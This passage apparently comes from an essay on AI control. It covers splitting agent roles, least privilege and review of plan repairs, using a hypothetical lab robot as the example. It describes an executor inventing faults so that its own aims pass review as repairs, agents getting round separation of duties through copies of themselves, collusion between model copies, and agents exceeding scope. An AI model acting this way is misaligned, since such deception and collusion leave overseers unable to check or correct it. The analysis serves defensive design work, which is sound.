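Step 6 mistakenly includes authority and aims in ability. A system's ability is what it could do if it had the necessary means and permission. Its authority is what people or other systems let it do, through passwords, tools, budgets and permissions. Its aims are the results it tries to bring about. The robot may be able to work out that the back door leads to the fridge, but have no authority to open that door because nobody has given it the keypad code. Its only aim may be to deliver the vial.

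The theorems about planning and repair all concern ability. A general repairer also needs authority to carry out its repairs, since any action it isn't allowed to take could be the only way to reach the goal. A company that wants its executor to deal with every failure alone therefore has to give it access to almost everything. An equally able executor with access to only four actions can still think of any repair, but it has to ask someone else to carry out most of them.

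Instructions alone are not enough to limit a model's authority. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them rule on 150 proposed actions, five times each. The models permitted the action in 78% of their decisions on plainly dangerous cases. Capable agents also exceeded their assigned scope in several tests during 2026. Designers therefore need to enforce limits outside the model, such as with a lock that opens only with a code the robot doesn't have.

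Greater ability also makes an executor's authority harder to limit. A capable executor may find a gap in its permissions that its designer missed, or persuade a technician to lend it credentials. A more capable executor therefore needs stronger access controls and contact with fewer people who could give it extra access.

### How accountants divide authority

Organisations have long divided authority among people of equal ability. Under separation of duties, nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Jing traces this principle to accounting and financial work, and it now also appears in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls.

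In a small company, one clerk might enter invoices and another release the payments. Although either could do the other's job, separating the roles protects the company because a thief would need both clerks' help to get a false invoice paid, or would have to deceive one of them. That protection would fail if the second clerk could change the amount after approval and then release the money. An executor that repairs its own plan without review does something similar.

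Jing built a system with a planner, a gate that approves or rejects each action, an executor, and an auditor that reviews the records. At first, the gate checked only a description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval for one file and then swap in another. Jing then tied each approval to the file's exact contents and made it valid for only one use. Under the same rule, a robot that repaired its plan at the lab door by switching from corridor A to corridor B would have to ask for approval again.

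Computer security adds the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) applies this to AI agents. The planner may need no tools, since it only reasons and writes a plan, and the executor gets access to a tool only for the step that uses it. Under this rule, the robot at the lab door would have permission to use only its badge. When it found that the badge reader didn't work, it would have to request access to the keypad, and someone could review the repair before granting access.

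Separating the roles also partly addresses the worry that a strong planner is nearly an agent. A planner without tools can influence the building only through a plan that somebody reads and somebody else carries out. It could still write a plan with a hidden purpose, so the reader has to check it carefully.

The comparison with clerks is imperfect because two clerks have separate interests and reputations, and each risks punishment for helping the other steal. Two copies of a model may be more like one clerk doing both jobs. Jing cites an industry analysis which warns that agents can get around separation of duties by sending their requests through one another. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to approve its own request might be able to have a copy of itself approve it.

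### Which benefits need a less able executor

The case for role separation includes several distinct benefits, and only one of them requires the executor to be less able than the planner.

| Claimed benefit | Does it need a less able executor? | Effect of unreviewed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the plan | No | The executor takes steps that nobody has read |
| Independent systems evaluate the plan | No, but the evaluators need different faults from the planner's | The new steps skip evaluation |
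| The task has limits on time and money | No, if something outside the executor enforces them | The limits still hold, but the executor chooses how to use what is left |
| The executor works in small steps | No | People can still stop it between steps, but nobody has checked where the steps lead |
| An outside system monitors execution | No, but the monitor must understand what it sees | The monitor has no approved plan to compare with the new steps |
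| The executor is too simple to scheme | Yes | A general repairer has already lost this benefit |

Readable plans are useful only if the executor follows them, and current agents often don't. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry them out in simulated households, on websites and in software projects. A program checked whether each run included every planned step in the right order, with extra actions allowed in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and task type. For plans of more than ten steps, no combination of model and task type passed more than about a third of the time.

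The same model wrote and executed each plan, so it probably didn't depart from the plans because it was unable to understand them. Some of the departures may have been sensible repairs, since the check did not distinguish good changes from careless ones. Long plans also have more chances to fail the check.

Oota and colleagues then used separate software to make execution follow the plan's structure. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. So holding an able executor to a plan need not make it less useful, although some of their software could revise the plan during execution. On the household tasks, the best method executed several candidate plans and kept the most promising result, so it would not help a robot that has only one vial.

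Limits on time and money work for executors of any ability, but they limit the harm an executor does only indirectly, by capping the resources it uses. A more able executor can do more in the same ten minutes, and the robot can set off the fire alarm in a second without spending any money.

Working in small steps gives people a chance to interrupt, but that helps only if they can tell when to do it. Suppose the robot switches off a motion alarm so that a technician can work near the badge reader. Twenty minutes later, it props the lab door open because the latch sticks. Each step seems reasonable alone, so a monitor has to know about both to see that together they leave the lab open and unguarded.

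A very capable executor might be able to hide its purpose from a much simpler monitor, which is a reason to use a capable monitor too. Drexler holds that any role can go to a highly capable system, so a company that uses strong models for execution can also use them for monitoring.

The last benefit in the table disappears once the robot has a model that can plan. The designer can no longer count on the executor being too simple to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Step 6 is correct about this benefit, and step 7 would follow if it were the only one.

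### The damage that unreviewed repairs do

The other benefits depend on the executor carrying out the plan that people approved. How often it departs from that plan depends on how often steps fail. If each step of an *n*-step plan fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the average number of failures is *np*. Suppose each failure needs one repair, and the repairs themselves always work.

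| Steps in the plan | Chance that each step fails | Runs that need a repair | Average repairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10% | 88% | 2 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 100 | 10% | more than 99.9% | 10 |

If each step of a 20-step plan has a 10% chance of failing, only 12% of runs go as approved. If the executor repairs the plan alone, the other 88% include steps that nobody has approved, unless a retry or an alternative already in the plan is enough. In most runs, then, the robot carries out a different plan from the one that was checked, even if that plan was readable and the evaluator was excellent.

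The damage grows with the length of each repair. When the robot detours through corridor B, it drops one approved step and adds two new ones. With two repairs of this size, it carries out 18 approved steps and four unapproved ones, so nearly a fifth of its actions are unreviewed. If the new steps also fail 10% of the time, and each of those failures needs two more steps, the average number of repairs rises from 2 to 2.5.

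Reviewing repairs takes much less time than reviewing every action. Someone approves the plan at the start and then, on average, two changes to it. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing the changes adds ten minutes to a run, whereas approving all 20 steps would take an hour and forty minutes. About 4% of runs would need five or more extra approvals, and a person who gets many of these requests may stop reading them carefully. If runs needed ten repairs each, it would be better to find out why so many steps fail.

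Real failures are often related. A power cut may stop several steps at once, and one repair may deal with all of them. The average number of failed steps is still two, but the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs go as approved and the total number of reviews may fall. A planner can reduce the number of reviews further by listing likely repairs in the original plan, where the evaluator sees them before anything goes wrong.

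The reviewer should also check the whole remaining plan, not only the changed steps, because a repair can change the result of a step that was already approved. For example, "leave the door as you found it" has a different result if a repair has propped the door open. The reviewer should take earlier repairs into account for the same reason. This makes each review longer, but the executor can help because it knows what happened at the door and can suggest a good repair without needing the authority to carry it out.

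The executor has to wait for review, and the vial may spoil before anyone answers. A robot in a fire may have no time to ask which exit to use. For such cases, the designer can approve a few emergency actions in advance, using the restrictions on repair actions described earlier.

### A change of plan presented as a repair

Review is weaker if an able executor has aims of its own. Suppose the robot wants to enter a storeroom behind corridor B. It could falsely report that the badge reader is broken and propose corridor B as a repair. If the reviewer knows about the failure only from the robot, the proposal looks sensible. A less able executor might never think of this, so ability matters even when the robot has little authority.

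Frequent honest repairs make a false one hard to notice. When an average run has two failures, a run with three is ordinary. Over 25 honest runs, the total number of failures would average 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.7. If the robot invented one failure in every run, the average total would rise to 75, and an auditor would soon become suspicious. A single invented failure in the whole series would raise it only to 51, too small a change for a count of repairs to reveal.

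A designer can make this kind of deception harder by getting evidence from sources the robot doesn't control. The badge reader can report its own faults, or the reviewer can check a separate camera. The designer can also let the planner write the repair, so that the robot chooses only which fault to report. The robot could still lie, but a false report of a dead reader would lead to the storeroom only if the planner chose that route.

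These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. The robot may know more about the building than the reviewer does, and may look for faults that nobody can check. Soares's dilemma still largely applies to such an executor, because someone has to find out whether its aims are acceptable. Separating the roles gives people more chances to catch the robot acting badly and reduces the harm from any single bad act.

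### When the same model fills every role

Two systems can let a bad repair through without any deception if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the executor overlooks 10% of dangerous flaws in its proposed repairs, and the evaluator overlooks 10% as well. The probability that both miss a given flaw is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the rate at which each one misses flaws and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of flaws get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If the two systems always miss the same flaws, it is 10%, and the evaluator might as well not be there.

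Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or base architecture.

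*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A different architecture may not be enough to prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI judge that grade work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used more expensive models from the same companies. Language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The data could not show why. The judges may have learned the same habits in training, or unstated grading conventions may have misled them all.

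None of these studies tested the review of repaired plans, so the correlation there is unknown. They suggest, though, that buying a better model for every role could make the roles less independent. A company that can afford only one different system should use it as the evaluator, whose job is to catch the other two roles' mistakes. A person or an ordinary program would probably differ more from the executor than a second language model would, though a program can check only what somebody has written into it.

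Copies of a model might also cooperate on purpose. In his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including a small number of participants, similar histories and objectives, free communication, and repeated decisions in which each can see what the others do. He therefore recommends using many different systems, with narrow channels between them and critics whose job is to find fault. Any one of these critics might then expose a scheme. People who disagree with Drexler think that systems much more capable than humans would find a way to cooperate whenever they all stood to gain, however their roles were arranged.

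A simple role-separated system can easily have most of the features on Drexler's list. It has three participants, perhaps copies of one model, and the executor and evaluator interact again at each repair. The designer could give the evaluator no memory of earlier reviews, but then the evaluator wouldn't know that the motion alarm was off when the robot asked to prop the door open. A separate program could instead give the evaluator a list of past repairs without passing on any messages from the executor. The evaluator would then know what had changed in the building, and the robot would have less opportunity to make a deal with it.
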